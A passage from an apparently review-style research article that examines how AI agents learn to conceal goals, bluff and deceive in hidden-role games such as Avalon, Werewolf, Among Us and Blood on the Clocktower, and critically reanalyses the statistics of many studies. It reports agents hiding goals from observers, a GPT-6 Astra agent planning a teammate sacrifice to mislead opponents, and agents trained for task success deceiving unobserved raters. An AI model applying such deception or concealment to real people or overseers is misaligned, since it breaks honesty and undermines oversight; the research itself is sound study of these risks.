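| PPO, game reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| PPO with deception bonus | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
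| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate views | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| D-BOS, k = 3, separate views | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

The ± figures are standard errors across three runs, and they are too large to show that the bonus did harm. In Avalon, one of the three runs with the bonus reached a win rate of 0.44, higher than any run with game reward alone, while the other two reached 0.15 and 0.14. Sane and colleagues also did not repeat the 2022 experiment exactly. They trained the agents in Rescue the General for 150 million steps, and in that game red's performance eventually collapsed under every method as blue learned to win. They were also comparing the bonus with a method of their own.

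Sane and colleagues argue that an agent trained with the bonus acts so cautiously that observers can easily recognise it. This is plausible, but win rates can't confirm it because they don't measure what the observers believed. They also call the bonus short-sighted because the program calculates it separately at each step, but that criticism is too strong. Since ρ is the observer's new belief divided by its old one, if later rewards count as much as early ones, the bonuses over a whole game add up to the logarithm of the first belief divided by the last. A red player that lowers blue's suspicion from 0.2 to 0.05 receives a total of ln(0.2/0.05), or about 1.39, whatever happens in between. An agent could therefore accept a penalty now in return for a larger bonus later. The more serious problem is that the bonus rewards red for looking innocent even when that doesn't help it win.

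The most convincing gain came in Avalon, from the version of D-BOS that predicted each observer's view. All three of its runs with k = 1 beat all three ordinary PPO runs. This suggests that a reward for winning can be enough to teach belief manipulation if the agent also has a way to predict how its actions affect others' beliefs. That fits the idea that useful manipulation is hard to discover from scratch. The result doesn't show that the agents won by deceiving, since they could also have gained by coordinating better with their evil partner.

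The evil agents trained with PPO on game reward alone also played poorly, winning about 34 per cent of games. Carminati and colleagues' equilibrium value for Avalon without special roles implies that well-coordinated evil players who respond optimally to their opponents should win at least 70 per cent. The PPO results are therefore weak evidence about what reward for winning would teach a more capable learner.

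### Hiding a goal without a model of the observer

Agents can also learn to hide information without estimating anyone's beliefs. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent that knew which of two places was its goal. A second agent had to infer the goal by watching the first, but the first trained alone and never met it. The researchers trained the first agent to maximise

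expected reward + β × I

where I is the mutual information between the goal and the agent's actions in each position, a measure of how much the actions reveal about the goal. If β is positive, the agent learns to make its goal obvious. If β is negative, it learns to hide it.

Suppose the two goals are equally likely and lie to the left and right. An agent that always turns towards its goal reveals one bit with its first move, which is enough to identify the goal. If the agent instead starts by walking straight ahead whichever goal it has, that move reveals nothing. Strouse and colleagues calculate I by averaging the logarithm of a ratio, which is the action's probability given the true goal divided by its probability averaged over both goals. The deception bonus uses the same kind of ratio, ρ, but with the observer's current belief in place of the fixed starting probabilities of the goals,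 so only the 2018 method can do without a model of the observer.

The first test used a five-by-five grid with the possible goals in the top corners. An agent trained to hide its goal moved up for as long as it could without lengthening its route before turning, while one trained to share its goal turned immediately. The observer took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it than when the first agent shared it. With no reward or penalty for revealing information, the observer's time was in between but closer to the time with sharing. Strouse and colleagues trained ten observers for each version of the first agent and reported the best one's result, so the delay wasn't just due to an observer that had learned badly.

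In that test, an agent could hide its goal without travelling farther because several routes to the goal were equally short. In a second game, the agents had to collect a key before entering one of two doors. The first agent could pick up a key that fitted only the correct door, which revealed its goal, or take a longer route to a master key that fitted both. The observer started closer to the doors, so it could win the race if it learned the goal early.

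Without a penalty for revealing information, the first agent never took the master key, and the observer beat or tied with it in nearly every game. With the penalty, the agent learned the detour in about half of the training runs, which started from different initial settings. The observer then beat or tied with it in far fewer than half of the games. The failed runs suggest that an agent can miss a way to conceal its goal when it requires a longer route, even if researchers reward concealment directly. The agent without the penalty had trained without a rival, so its reward gave it no reason to take a longer route. Its failure to hide its goal therefore doesn't show that competition can't teach hiding.

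This method teaches concealment rather than deception, because an observer who learns nothing from the actions keeps its original guess of 1/2 for each goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) studied a similar problem, in which an agent must reach its goal efficiently while keeping its reward function private. An example is a commander who moves troops without revealing their destination. The paper's agent, DEAM, was more deceptive than an honest agent and performed about as well as an optimal version that had a model of its environment. Here too, the designers made hiding part of the objective, so the result shows that agents can learn to hide their reward function, but not that they would do so if rewarded only for winning.

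### When winning is enough

In clearer cases, agents have learned to mislead without a bonus for doing so. In their review of earlier work, Aitchison and colleagues mention robots that evolved deceptive signals unprompted. A more recent example is Solly, a self-play agent for Liar's Poker, in which players make claims about hidden hands and opponents can challenge them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* reports that Solly tended to bluff more than humans did when using a rule that let it bid again. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) found that training language agents for task success alone raised their deception rates to nearly 100 per cent when human raters could not see everything the agents did.

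Bluffing in Liar's Poker is much easier to discover than deception in Rescue the General. A false bid takes one action, an untrained agent will make one by chance, and its success or failure soon becomes clear. An agent can learn to bluff by trial and error without representing anyone's beliefs, because it only needs to learn which bids tend to win with which hands. In Rescue the General, a red player may have to behave like a blue player for a long time and then attack at the right moment.

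## How well do current language models work out hidden roles?

Unlike DeepRole, a language model can use what the players say to one another. Suppose D says during a game of Avalon, "B and C did well last time, so let's send them again." A listener has to work out that D is claiming B and C are both good, and then check that claim against the record. If D voted against sending B and C the first time, either he has changed his mind or he is hiding something. The listener also has to consider D's motive, because the remark is evidence about D's own role. A good D would make it because he trusts B and C, but an evil D could make it to get a partner onto the next team.

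Researchers have tested how well language models work out hidden roles without reinforcement learning in the game, either from a prompt alone or with an extra program that tracks roles. Most scores are for models released in 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Survival* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, on Werewolf and found that models did best in roles with private information, such as the witch and the seer. No comparable score appears to be public for a model released since mid-2026.

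### A solver for claims and votes

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CSP4SDG*, divided the work between a language model and a solver, a program that looks for role assignments that fit a list of conditions. GPT-4.1 mini reads the game log and turns events and remarks into these conditions. Some are certain, such as a mission result, and the solver uses them to delete impossible assignments, as DeepRole does. Claims such as "I am Percival", and weaker signs such as a vote for a team, only change the scores of the assignments that remain. The score of an assignment a is

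S(a) = wⁿ × (1 + h)

where n is the number of claims that are true under a, w is a large weight, and h is the total weight of the weaker signs that fit a. In the main version, a sign weighs more if it does more to reduce the uncertainty about roles. The solver then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

Suppose w is 10, and D and E both claim to be Percival. An assignment in which D is Percival and the weaker signs are worth 0.5 scores 10 × 1.5 = 15. One in which E is Percival and the signs are worth 0.2 scores 12. If neither claim is true and the signs are again worth 0.2, the score is 1.2. The solver thus checks claims against the facts and against each other, but it gives a claim the same weight whether or not the speaker gains by it.

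Xu and colleagues tested the solver and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 21 recorded six-player Avalon games with chat. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the players' true roles, from three players' points of view.

| Method | Servant (ordinary good player) | Percival | Assassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Solver, certain facts only | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
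| Solver, with claims and weaker signs | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini, shown the solver's probabilities | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The random-guess baseline for Percival leaves out what he learns about Merlin and Morgana. Guessing with that knowledge would score 0.61, so the solver improves on guessing by less than it appears to. Its scores for the servant may also overstate its ability. Using only facts that were certain, it scored 0.56 in these games but 0.39 in six-player games from a much larger archive without chat.

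GPT-4o mini scored below chance from all three viewpoints, and larger models did little better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released by April 2025, scored between 0.15 and 0.17 as a servant. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models lack the combinatorial reasoning these games require. But a servant who knew his own role and was wrong about everyone else would score one in six, or 0.17. Scores at or below that level suggest that the models often failed to report even the role on their own card. The paper describes a prompt containing the chat and the public events. If that prompt left out the private information that the solver received, missing information accounts for part of the gap between the models and the solver.

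In 44 recorded Mafia games, GPT-4o mini labelled 62 per cent of players correctly from an outsider's viewpoint when it read the whole conversation, and 72 per cent when it read only the latest turn. The random baseline of 68 per cent implies that about 80 per cent of the players were innocent, so labelling everyone innocent would have been more accurate than either result. The solver's best guess was right for 90 per cent of players when it used only facts known for certain, but for only 76 per cent when it also took the players' suspicions into account.

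### Giving the beliefs to a graph

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, also keep beliefs outside the language model, but their agent, GRAIL, plays whole games. It plays six-player Avalon without Merlin and only on the good side. It stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a structure that links unknown quantities (here, the players' roles) to the rules and evidence that bear on them. One rule requires exactly two evil players. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games without their chat, estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the teams, votes and mission results so far.

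An algorithm called max-product belief propagation combines the estimates with the rule and looks for the most likely complete assignment. GRAIL's belief about a player depends on the most likely assignment in which that player is evil, rather than on the total probability of all such assignments, so it can lose information. In the earlier example with one fail card and a sabotage rate of 0.8, adding up the possible pairs gave B a 0.55 probability of being evil. Max-product would give 0.5, because the most likely pair that includes B is as probable as the most likely pair without B.

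GRAIL's language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL turns "higher" into a prior probability of 0.5 + β that the player is evil, and "lower" into 0.5 − β. If β is 0.1, "higher" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, moving a suspicion of 0.50 to 0.60. If β is 0.3, the same answer would move it to 0.80. Rahimirad and colleagues keep β close to zero early in the game and raise it later. The agent then votes by a fixed rule, approving a team only if each member is more likely to be good than evil. The language model writes the agent's messages.

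GRAIL agents using GPT-4.1 won 60 of 80 games against four kinds of evil team. DeepSeek-R1, a large model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, did about as well without a graph, winning 57. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini, from April 2025, won 30. GRAIL needed far fewer tokens (pieces of text) than DeepSeek-R1, generating 184 per round compared with 2,176.

Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 won less often than the full model. In a separate test of 40 games per model, the full 671-billion-parameter model won 85 per cent. Distilled versions, which are smaller models trained on its output, won 57 per cent with 70 billion parameters and 35 per cent with 8 billion. GRAIL won 78 per cent using Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model without special training in reasoning. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, flagged 20 to 33 per cent of the DeepSeek agents' messages as referring to events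 that hadn't happened.

Rahimirad and colleagues then had three agents and one person play good against two people playing evil. Good won 10 of 15 games when the agents were GRAIL and 4 of 15 when they were o4-mini, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL also judged proposed teams more accurately than its human teammates did. The researchers call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat humans in a controlled study, but its opponents were novices, and 15 games are too few to show more than that its true win rate is between about 40 and 85 per cent. In the equilibrium that Carminati and colleagues computed for six players without special roles, good wins only one game in three. The evil players in this study therefore played far from perfectly, and GRAIL's network had learned from the habits of people playing the same game.

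### Naming the fascists

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) asked models directly for the roles of other players in Secret Hitler. In the five-player game, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, discards one and hands the other two to the chancellor, who plays one. Liberals win by playing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by playing six fascist policies, or by electing Hitler chancellor after three fascist policies have been played. A fascist policy is only weak evidence against the pair who played it, because all three cards may have been fascist.

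Each model played as a liberal with four simple bots that kept a reputation score for every player. After each round, the model named every other player's role or answered "unknown", which counted as wrong. The models date from December 2024 to April 2025.

| Model | All roles correct (%) | Liberals correct (%) | Fascists correct (%) | Hitler correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
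| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9 | 30.1 | 53.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 44.3 | 40.1 | 61.2 | 36.1 |
| Random roles in the right proportions | 37.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| "Liberal" for everyone | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two reasoning models, Qwen 3 and R1 Distill, beat 37.5 per cent, which Bauer uses as the chance level. No model reached the 50 per cent that a liberal would get at the start of the game by calling every other player a liberal.

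Yet the two reasoning models' answers did reflect some evidence from the play. For a player who ignores the evidence, the percentages in the last three columns can't add up to more than 100, because naming one role more often means naming the others less often. R1 Distill's add up to 137 and Qwen 3's to 126. The other three models' totals are below 100, but "unknown" answers lower the total, so these models may have used some evidence too.

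Accuracy in Werewolf was also low. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had agents name every role after the second day's discussion in a seven-player game. Two prompted agents using Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, were right 22.4 and 25.8 per cent of the time. An ordinary villager who assigned the other six roles at random at the start of the game would be right 28 per cent of the time.

Bauer has no human scores for naming roles, so he compared decisions. Models and bots took over a late round in games recorded between experienced players, and he checked how often they voted as the human had, counting only cases in which they had also nominated a chancellor from the same side. A bot with fixed rules agreed with the human 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning switched off, 59.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 53.8 per cent for a random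 player.

This comparison is a poor test of how well the models work out hidden roles. When the bot plays a liberal, it approves every government, so it never estimates anyone's role. When it plays a fascist, it approves only governments that include a member of its own side, and it already knows who those players are. The models clearly voted differently from experts, but a player could match the experts on these votes without working out who was who.

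Other comparisons with human games are also hard to interpret. Human liberals won 44.8 per cent of their games and the models won between 27.9 and 50.3 per cent, but the humans played each other while the models played bots. Human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average and the models' games about 8. Bauer attributes the shorter games to the models' readiness to approve governments, but most of the human games had seven players instead of five, which could also have made them longer.

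### Who suspects whom

None of these tests measures whether an agent knows how the other players see it. In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave an agent an explicit model of how those players see it in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night, one discussion and one vote. In their version, one werewolf plays against four villagers with different powers.

A language model first reduces each remark to a speaker, an action and a target, such as "Ben suspects Ana". A separate network with 25 million parameters reads the sequence and produces a table of how strongly each player suspects every other player of being the werewolf. The network can also use facial expressions and tone of voice. Suppose the agent is playing as Ana, and the table puts Ben's suspicion of her at 0.5, Chloe's at 0.2, and Dov's and Eva's at 0.1 each, a total of 0.9. A search program tries combinations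 of up to three statements by Ana, predicts the table that would follow each one, and chooses the combination with the lowest total suspicion of her. The language model then puts those statements into words.

The network learned these second-order beliefs directly, first from 5,000 games in which language models reported whom they suspected after every speech, and then from 184 games between people. Its table therefore predicts whom players would say they suspect, whether or not those suspicions are correct. *MultiMind* reports no accuracy for identifying the real werewolf.

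In 400 games with mixed groups of agents, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash, MultiMind won 49.8 per cent of the time and the next best agent won 42.3 per cent. The researchers did not remove MultiMind's second-order beliefs (its estimates of who suspected whom) to test whether they explained the advantage. They replaced the network with Gemini's own estimates of these suspicions, which left the win rate about the same (53 per cent against 51). They also tried other search methods and removed the facial and vocal cues, but every version still planned its remarks using a table of the others' suspicions. A fair comparison would keep the search but plan with beliefs about roles alone.

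Some indirect evidence suggests that the table was useful. When the program searched 500 possibilities instead of 200, its win rate rose from 51 to 66 per cent over 100 games at each setting. If the table had contained nothing relevant, searching it more thoroughly should not have helped. But the program could have benefited from avoiding remarks that anyone would find suspicious, and a much simpler model might also predict those.

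### Missing beliefs or unused ones?

A model that does poorly may have no stable beliefs about roles, or it may have them and not act on them. Low scores for naming roles seem to favour the first explanation, but these scores depend on what the model reports. In The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues' probes recovered more than the models reported, although the updates the probes detected became less accurate within a few turns.

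Bauer found that Llama 3.3 70B identified roles less accurately when it kept notes, which suggests that forgetting was not its main problem. It named 43.1 per cent of roles correctly without special prompting, 38.8 per cent when it kept notes between rounds, and 37.5 per cent when it also reasoned in writing before each action. Models in his main comparison used both notes and written reasoning by default, so they might have scored higher without them. Notes may reduce accuracy because the model rereads any mistaken suspicion every round.

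The last row of Xu and colleagues' Avalon table is further evidence of unstable beliefs. GPT-4o mini had the solver's probabilities in its prompt, yet as a servant it gave the true roles an average probability of only 0.12, while the solver gave them 0.60. In the archive without chat, a model with the same help scored 0.39 as a servant, close to the solver's 0.42. The model could evidently read the solver's probabilities, but it didn't stick to them when it also had a conversation to read. The task was only to state probabilities, so this was not a failure to act on beliefs. In Yang and colleagues' Werewolf tests, accusations also swayed models that distrusted the accuser. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that agents in WOLF, another Werewolf test, judged whether remarks were deceptive with only about 52 per cent accuracy, but cautions that this was measured against the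 speakers' own reports.

Rahimirad and colleagues came closest to testing whether models fail to use what they believe. In one version of GRAIL, they removed the graph's evidence, so the fixed voting rule acted only on the language model's judgements of who seemed more or less suspicious. With Llama 3.1 405B, this version won 42 per cent of 40 games, compared with 10 per cent when the same model made all the decisions itself, so the model had useful suspicions that it failed to act on. In the chat logs, the good agents gave in when evil players asked to join the team, which may explain the difference.

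The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the opposite result, winning 18 per cent of games with the fixed rule and 35 per cent when it decided for itself. The rule received only "higher", "lower" or "same" for each player, so it may have lacked details that the model used in its own decisions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama won almost no games either way, which is consistent with it having few useful beliefs to act on.

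Outside these games, language models also fail to apply what they can correctly report. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) had models play a character who overhears a conversation in a language he doesn't understand. Most of the 11 open-weight models correctly identified what the character could perceive, but in most replies they used information that he couldn't have had. The mismatch between beliefs and actions in the audit by Gao and colleagues is weaker evidence, because the audit included werewolves, who may act against their beliefs to deceive other players.

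Researchers could separate the two explanations in other games by recording an agent's full role probabilities before each vote, then replaying the game using a simple rule to choose votes from those probabilities. If the rule wins more often than the agent, the agent is failing to use its beliefs. If the agent and the rule both do badly but a solver with the same evidence does well, the agent's beliefs are the problem.

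## How well do current language models conceal and deceive?

An impostor can win without deceiving anyone, by killing crewmates quickly while they are apart or by surviving while they wrongly accuse each other. To tell whether a language model deceives, researchers therefore need to examine what it says or what the other players believe afterwards. They have done both with models that were given a role and instructions but no training in the game.

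### Suspicion before and after a meeting

In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's benchmark, language models play a text version of Among Us on a map with 14 rooms, with four or five crewmates against one or two impostors. At every meeting, the program prompts each living player to estimate how likely each of the others is to be an impostor and to state its intended vote. It does this before anyone speaks and again just before the vote, so a change in the answers reflects the discussion rather than what players saw on the map.

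Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,920 games, one model played every role, and in another 6,798, one model played the crewmates and a different one played the impostors.

The central metric, deceptive efficacy, is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a meeting:

ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

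Suppose Ana is the impostor, and Ben, Chloe and Dov start the meeting with suspicions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. If all three end it at 0.3, their suspicions fall by 0.2, 0 and 0.1, and ΔS is 0.1. A negative ΔS means the crewmates left the meeting more suspicious of her than they entered it.

Mirakhor calculates seven other metrics from the players' answers and the game's records.

| Metric | What it measures |
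|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How well a player's suspicions match the true roles (a Brier score) |
| Social influence | How far the other players' average voting intentions move during the meeting |
| Belief volatility | How far one player's own suspicions move during the meeting |
| Intra-faction consensus | How closely one side agrees on whom to vote for |
| Alibi grounding | The number of rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by the number it claimed or visited |
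| Zero-shot coordination | Whether teammates spread out over the map and make overlapping claims about where they were |
| Objective-viability trade-off | The harmonic mean of how long a player survives and how much it achieves (tasks for a crewmate, kills for an impostor) |

For example, an impostor that visited Admin, Medbay and Storage but claims to have been in Admin and Electrical has an alibi grounding of 1/4. If it kills two of four crewmates and survives to the end, its trade-off score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

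The social influence formula leaves out the speaker's own vote but doesn't separate the effect of the speaker's words from the effect of anyone else's, which makes the score hard to interpret. A silent player would therefore get a high score in a meeting where somebody else changed everyone's mind.

### Did the impostors deceive anyone?

In the games where one model played every role, all 21 models had a negative average deceptive efficacy, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Crewmates became more suspicious of the real impostors during meetings, by up to 17 percentage points on average. Impostors still won about 26 per cent of these games. A lone impostor won only 6 to 8 per cent of the time, while two impostors won 54 per cent of games against four crewmates and 35 per cent against five. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

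That conclusion is too strong. A negative ΔS doesn't mean that deception failed, because crewmates also share true evidence in meetings. If Ben saw Ana beside the body, suspicion of her might have risen from 0.3 to 0.8 had she said nothing. A good lie that holds suspicion to 0.4 still gives a ΔS of −0.1. As with the deception bonus in Rescue the General, no impostor could average a positive ΔS against crewmates who reasoned perfectly. A better test would compare each meeting with a rerun in which the impostor stays silent or makes a neutral remark.

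Impostors also had individual successes that the averages don't show. The model with the value of −0.005, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had a standard deviation of 0.150 over 311 measurements, so suspicion of its impostors must have fallen in some meetings and risen in others.

ΔS also leaves out any deception before the meeting. An impostor that pretends to repair wiring in front of a crewmate may already have earned that crewmate's trust by the time the program first asks about suspicions. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that text-only games can't properly test this non-verbal deception, and introduces a version of Among Us in the 3D game Minecraft, where agents see one another move and act.

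Mirakhor's program also supplies impostors with lies. After a kill, it gives the impostor an alibi and a choice of three stories: claim it was somewhere safe, frame a crewmate, or say the victim was alive in another room. It also makes the impostor rewrite remarks that give away the crime. With this filter, 54.6 per cent of impostors' remarks contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8 per cent without it. However, the program checks claims about locations against its records and can mark them as lies in the listeners' prompts, which may make a false alibi harder to maintain than in the ordinary game.

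The metrics also depend on whether players report their beliefs accurately. Mirakhor says they do, because in games between different models the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only about one percentage point on average. But in that data only 2 to 6 per cent of the players being judged were impostors, although the rules imply 20 to 40 per cent at the start of a game. Something appears to have gone wrong in the count, and a player who called almost everyone innocent would look well calibrated on such data. Where one model played every role, the share of impostors was a plausible 29 per cent or so, and the average gap was about 11 points. (Mirakhor also describes detection as solved, but with two impostors the crewmates' average score was no better than a base-rate guess.)

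### What an impostor's rating measures

Mirakhor's other main claim is that ratings based on wins don't measure deception. Mirakhor rated each model separately as crewmate and as impostor, using the games between different models. Crewmate ratings correlated with detection at 0.81. Impostor ratings correlated with deceptive efficacy at only 0.22, compared with 0.47 for the trade-off between kills and survival.

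The last correlation should be positive, since impostors usually win by killing crewmates. The correlation of 0.22 is also very uncertain. With only 20 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong link between deceiving and winning. Mirakhor gives a narrower interval, −0.10 to 0.42, but obtained it by resampling games and meetings while keeping the same 20 models.

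Larger models were better at detecting impostors but did not have higher deceptive efficacy. When one model plays both sides, though, a more capable impostor also faces more capable crewmates, which could hide an improvement. An older study, *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), reached a different conclusion about what makes an impostor win. It had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a text game in which one player secretly murders the others. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, which O'Gara attributes to better persuasion in the discussions rather than different actions. The killers' denials and accusations measurably affected the votes. AmongUs-X measures suspicion instead of votes, and an impostor can survive a meeting that raises suspicion of it if another player is suspected more.

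### An expendable teammate

More recent models have carried out plans that depend on several other players' beliefs. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) describes his tests with Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a role with its own power. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills somebody each night. The good players win by executing the Demon.

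In one game, copies of GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, was pretending to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after he dies. Another good player, the Undertaker, learns the role of anyone the group executes. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, writing, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

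The plan required Alex to predict a chain of beliefs. First, the good players had to find Harper's accusation credible enough to execute Alex. Then the Undertaker would learn that Alex was the Baron and tell the others, who would believe it and wonder how Harper had known. Alex expected them to attribute this knowledge to the Investigator's power because they would think a Demon was unlikely to give up a teammate. The plan depended on this last prediction, which was a belief about the good players' beliefs about evil players.

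Each step went as Alex had hoped. The good players executed him, the Undertaker truthfully reported Alex's role, Harper became the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

Bayes' rule shows why the sacrifice was persuasive. Suppose a good player starts with a probability of 0.5 that Harper is the real Investigator, and expects a real Investigator to accuse an evil player 80 per cent of the time. The Undertaker's report raises that probability to 0.89 if the player thinks a Demon would accuse a teammate 10 per cent of the time, but only to 0.62 if the player thinks a Demon would do so half the time. The trick works best on players who don't expect it, as does an evil player's restraint on an early mission in Avalon.

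Alex's message is better evidence of deception than the win, because Alex wrote it before the accusation and described the intended effect on the other players' beliefs. But Patel chose this game because it impressed him, so the game doesn't show how often models make such plans or how often the plans fail.

### What 430 points measure

Patel ranked the models by running 386 games, each with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. He used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The usual formula turns this into an expected win rate of

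1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 0.92

The rating combines games on both sides, so the 430 points don't measure an improvement in deception alone. Astra could have gained many of them by getting better at finding the Demon or at coordinating with its own copies. On Clocktower Radio, a separate hobby leaderboard for the same game, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost identical ratings, 1747 and 1743, but different win rates on each side. Kimi won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while MiMo won 88 per cent as good and 58 per cent as evil. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so luck may explain part of the difference.

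The sides may also be unequal, which a rating for each side would show. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor compared 37 pairs of models with each model playing each side, and in 26 of them the crewmates won more often whichever model played them.

Patel is a journalist and podcast host who spent about $20,000 on the project and published the results himself, without peer review. His 386 games are also a small sample for ranking several models, especially if each pair played only a few times.

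### What counts as deceptive?

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to score deception and its detection separately for each statement. Language models played 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or invented something. The other players judged the same statement.

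According to the abstract, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31 per cent of their turns, but in the paper's results they called 56 of their 74 statements (76 per cent) deceptive. The total number of statements is also unclear. It is 7,320 in the abstract, but the breakdown by role adds up to 324, and the reported average of 32.4 per game would make 3,240. The paper doesn't name the model that played.

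Villagers called 107 of their own 150 statements (71 per cent) deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves did. An honest villager who keeps a suspicion to himself may report an omission, and WOLF counts that as deception even if nobody comes to believe something false, so its figures mix deception with ordinary caution.

The detection scores also need to be compared with a base rate, because 72 per cent of the judgements in the published counts concerned statements that the speaker had called deceptive. A player who flagged every statement would have been right 72 per cent of the time. The models were right 57 per cent of the time by those counts, and 52 per cent according to the abstract. The statements they flagged were deceptive 77 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 72 per cent expected from flagging at random.

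Agarwal and colleagues report that players flagged 57.5 per cent of omissions, 51 per cent of statements that the speaker called truthful, and 40 per cent of inventions. These figures suggest the opposite of their claim that omissions tend to escape notice while inventions attract suspicion.

The honest side looks very different under a stricter definition of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a language model to judge whether Among Us players' remarks asserted something the speaker knew to be false. Crewmates' remarks rarely did. To obtain 1,616 examples of lying crewmates, the researchers had to replay situations and instruct the model playing the crewmate to state a particular falsehood.

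This definition is clearer, but it leaves out statements that mislead without being false, and the researchers excluded these from their data. Such statements may be the main way impostors deceive. *Lies We Can See* reports that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study of a text-based Among Us, found that impostors relied on equivocation (evasive or ambiguous wording) rather than outright lies. For example, an impostor who says "I was around Electrical earlier" may be telling the truth about a room it left before the murder.

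### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. Each GPT-4o game had two mafia members and eight ordinary players, who could choose when to speak. The researchers removed the roles of eliminated players from the transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafia members. They treated a wrong answer as a sign of successful deception.

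| Transcript up to | At least one correct, GPT-4o games | At least one correct, human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52% of 111 | 59% of 87 |
| Two names at random | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this setting, but the difference could easily be luck. Even if every transcript came from a separate game, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall gap would run from about −8 to +20 percentage points, and the same games appear up to four times, which adds to the uncertainty. Part of the gap also comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points on the GPT-4o games and by 18.3 points on the human ones. By day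 4 it did better on the GPT-4o games, although very few games lasted that long.

The GPT-4o transcripts were also much longer than the human ones, averaging about 30,000 words per game compared with about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't make the detector less accurate, since its accuracy rose when it was given more days of a game. But each extra day adds evidence as well as words, so accuracy could rise even if longer transcripts are harder to judge. The human players were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and may have had little experience of the game.

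The detector's accuracy also depends on how the innocent players behave, which is a more basic problem. In one game, it wrongly flagged an innocent player called Ronny as mafia, partly because he kept redirecting suspicion towards others. Kao and colleagues credit the mafia with blending in, but here an innocent player behaved like a stereotype of the mafia. If every copy of GPT-4o writes the same way, the mafia can go unnoticed without any particular skill. Kao and colleagues also count everything a mafia member says as a lie, and they don't test whether the other players believed any of it.

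### Detecting deception in the activations

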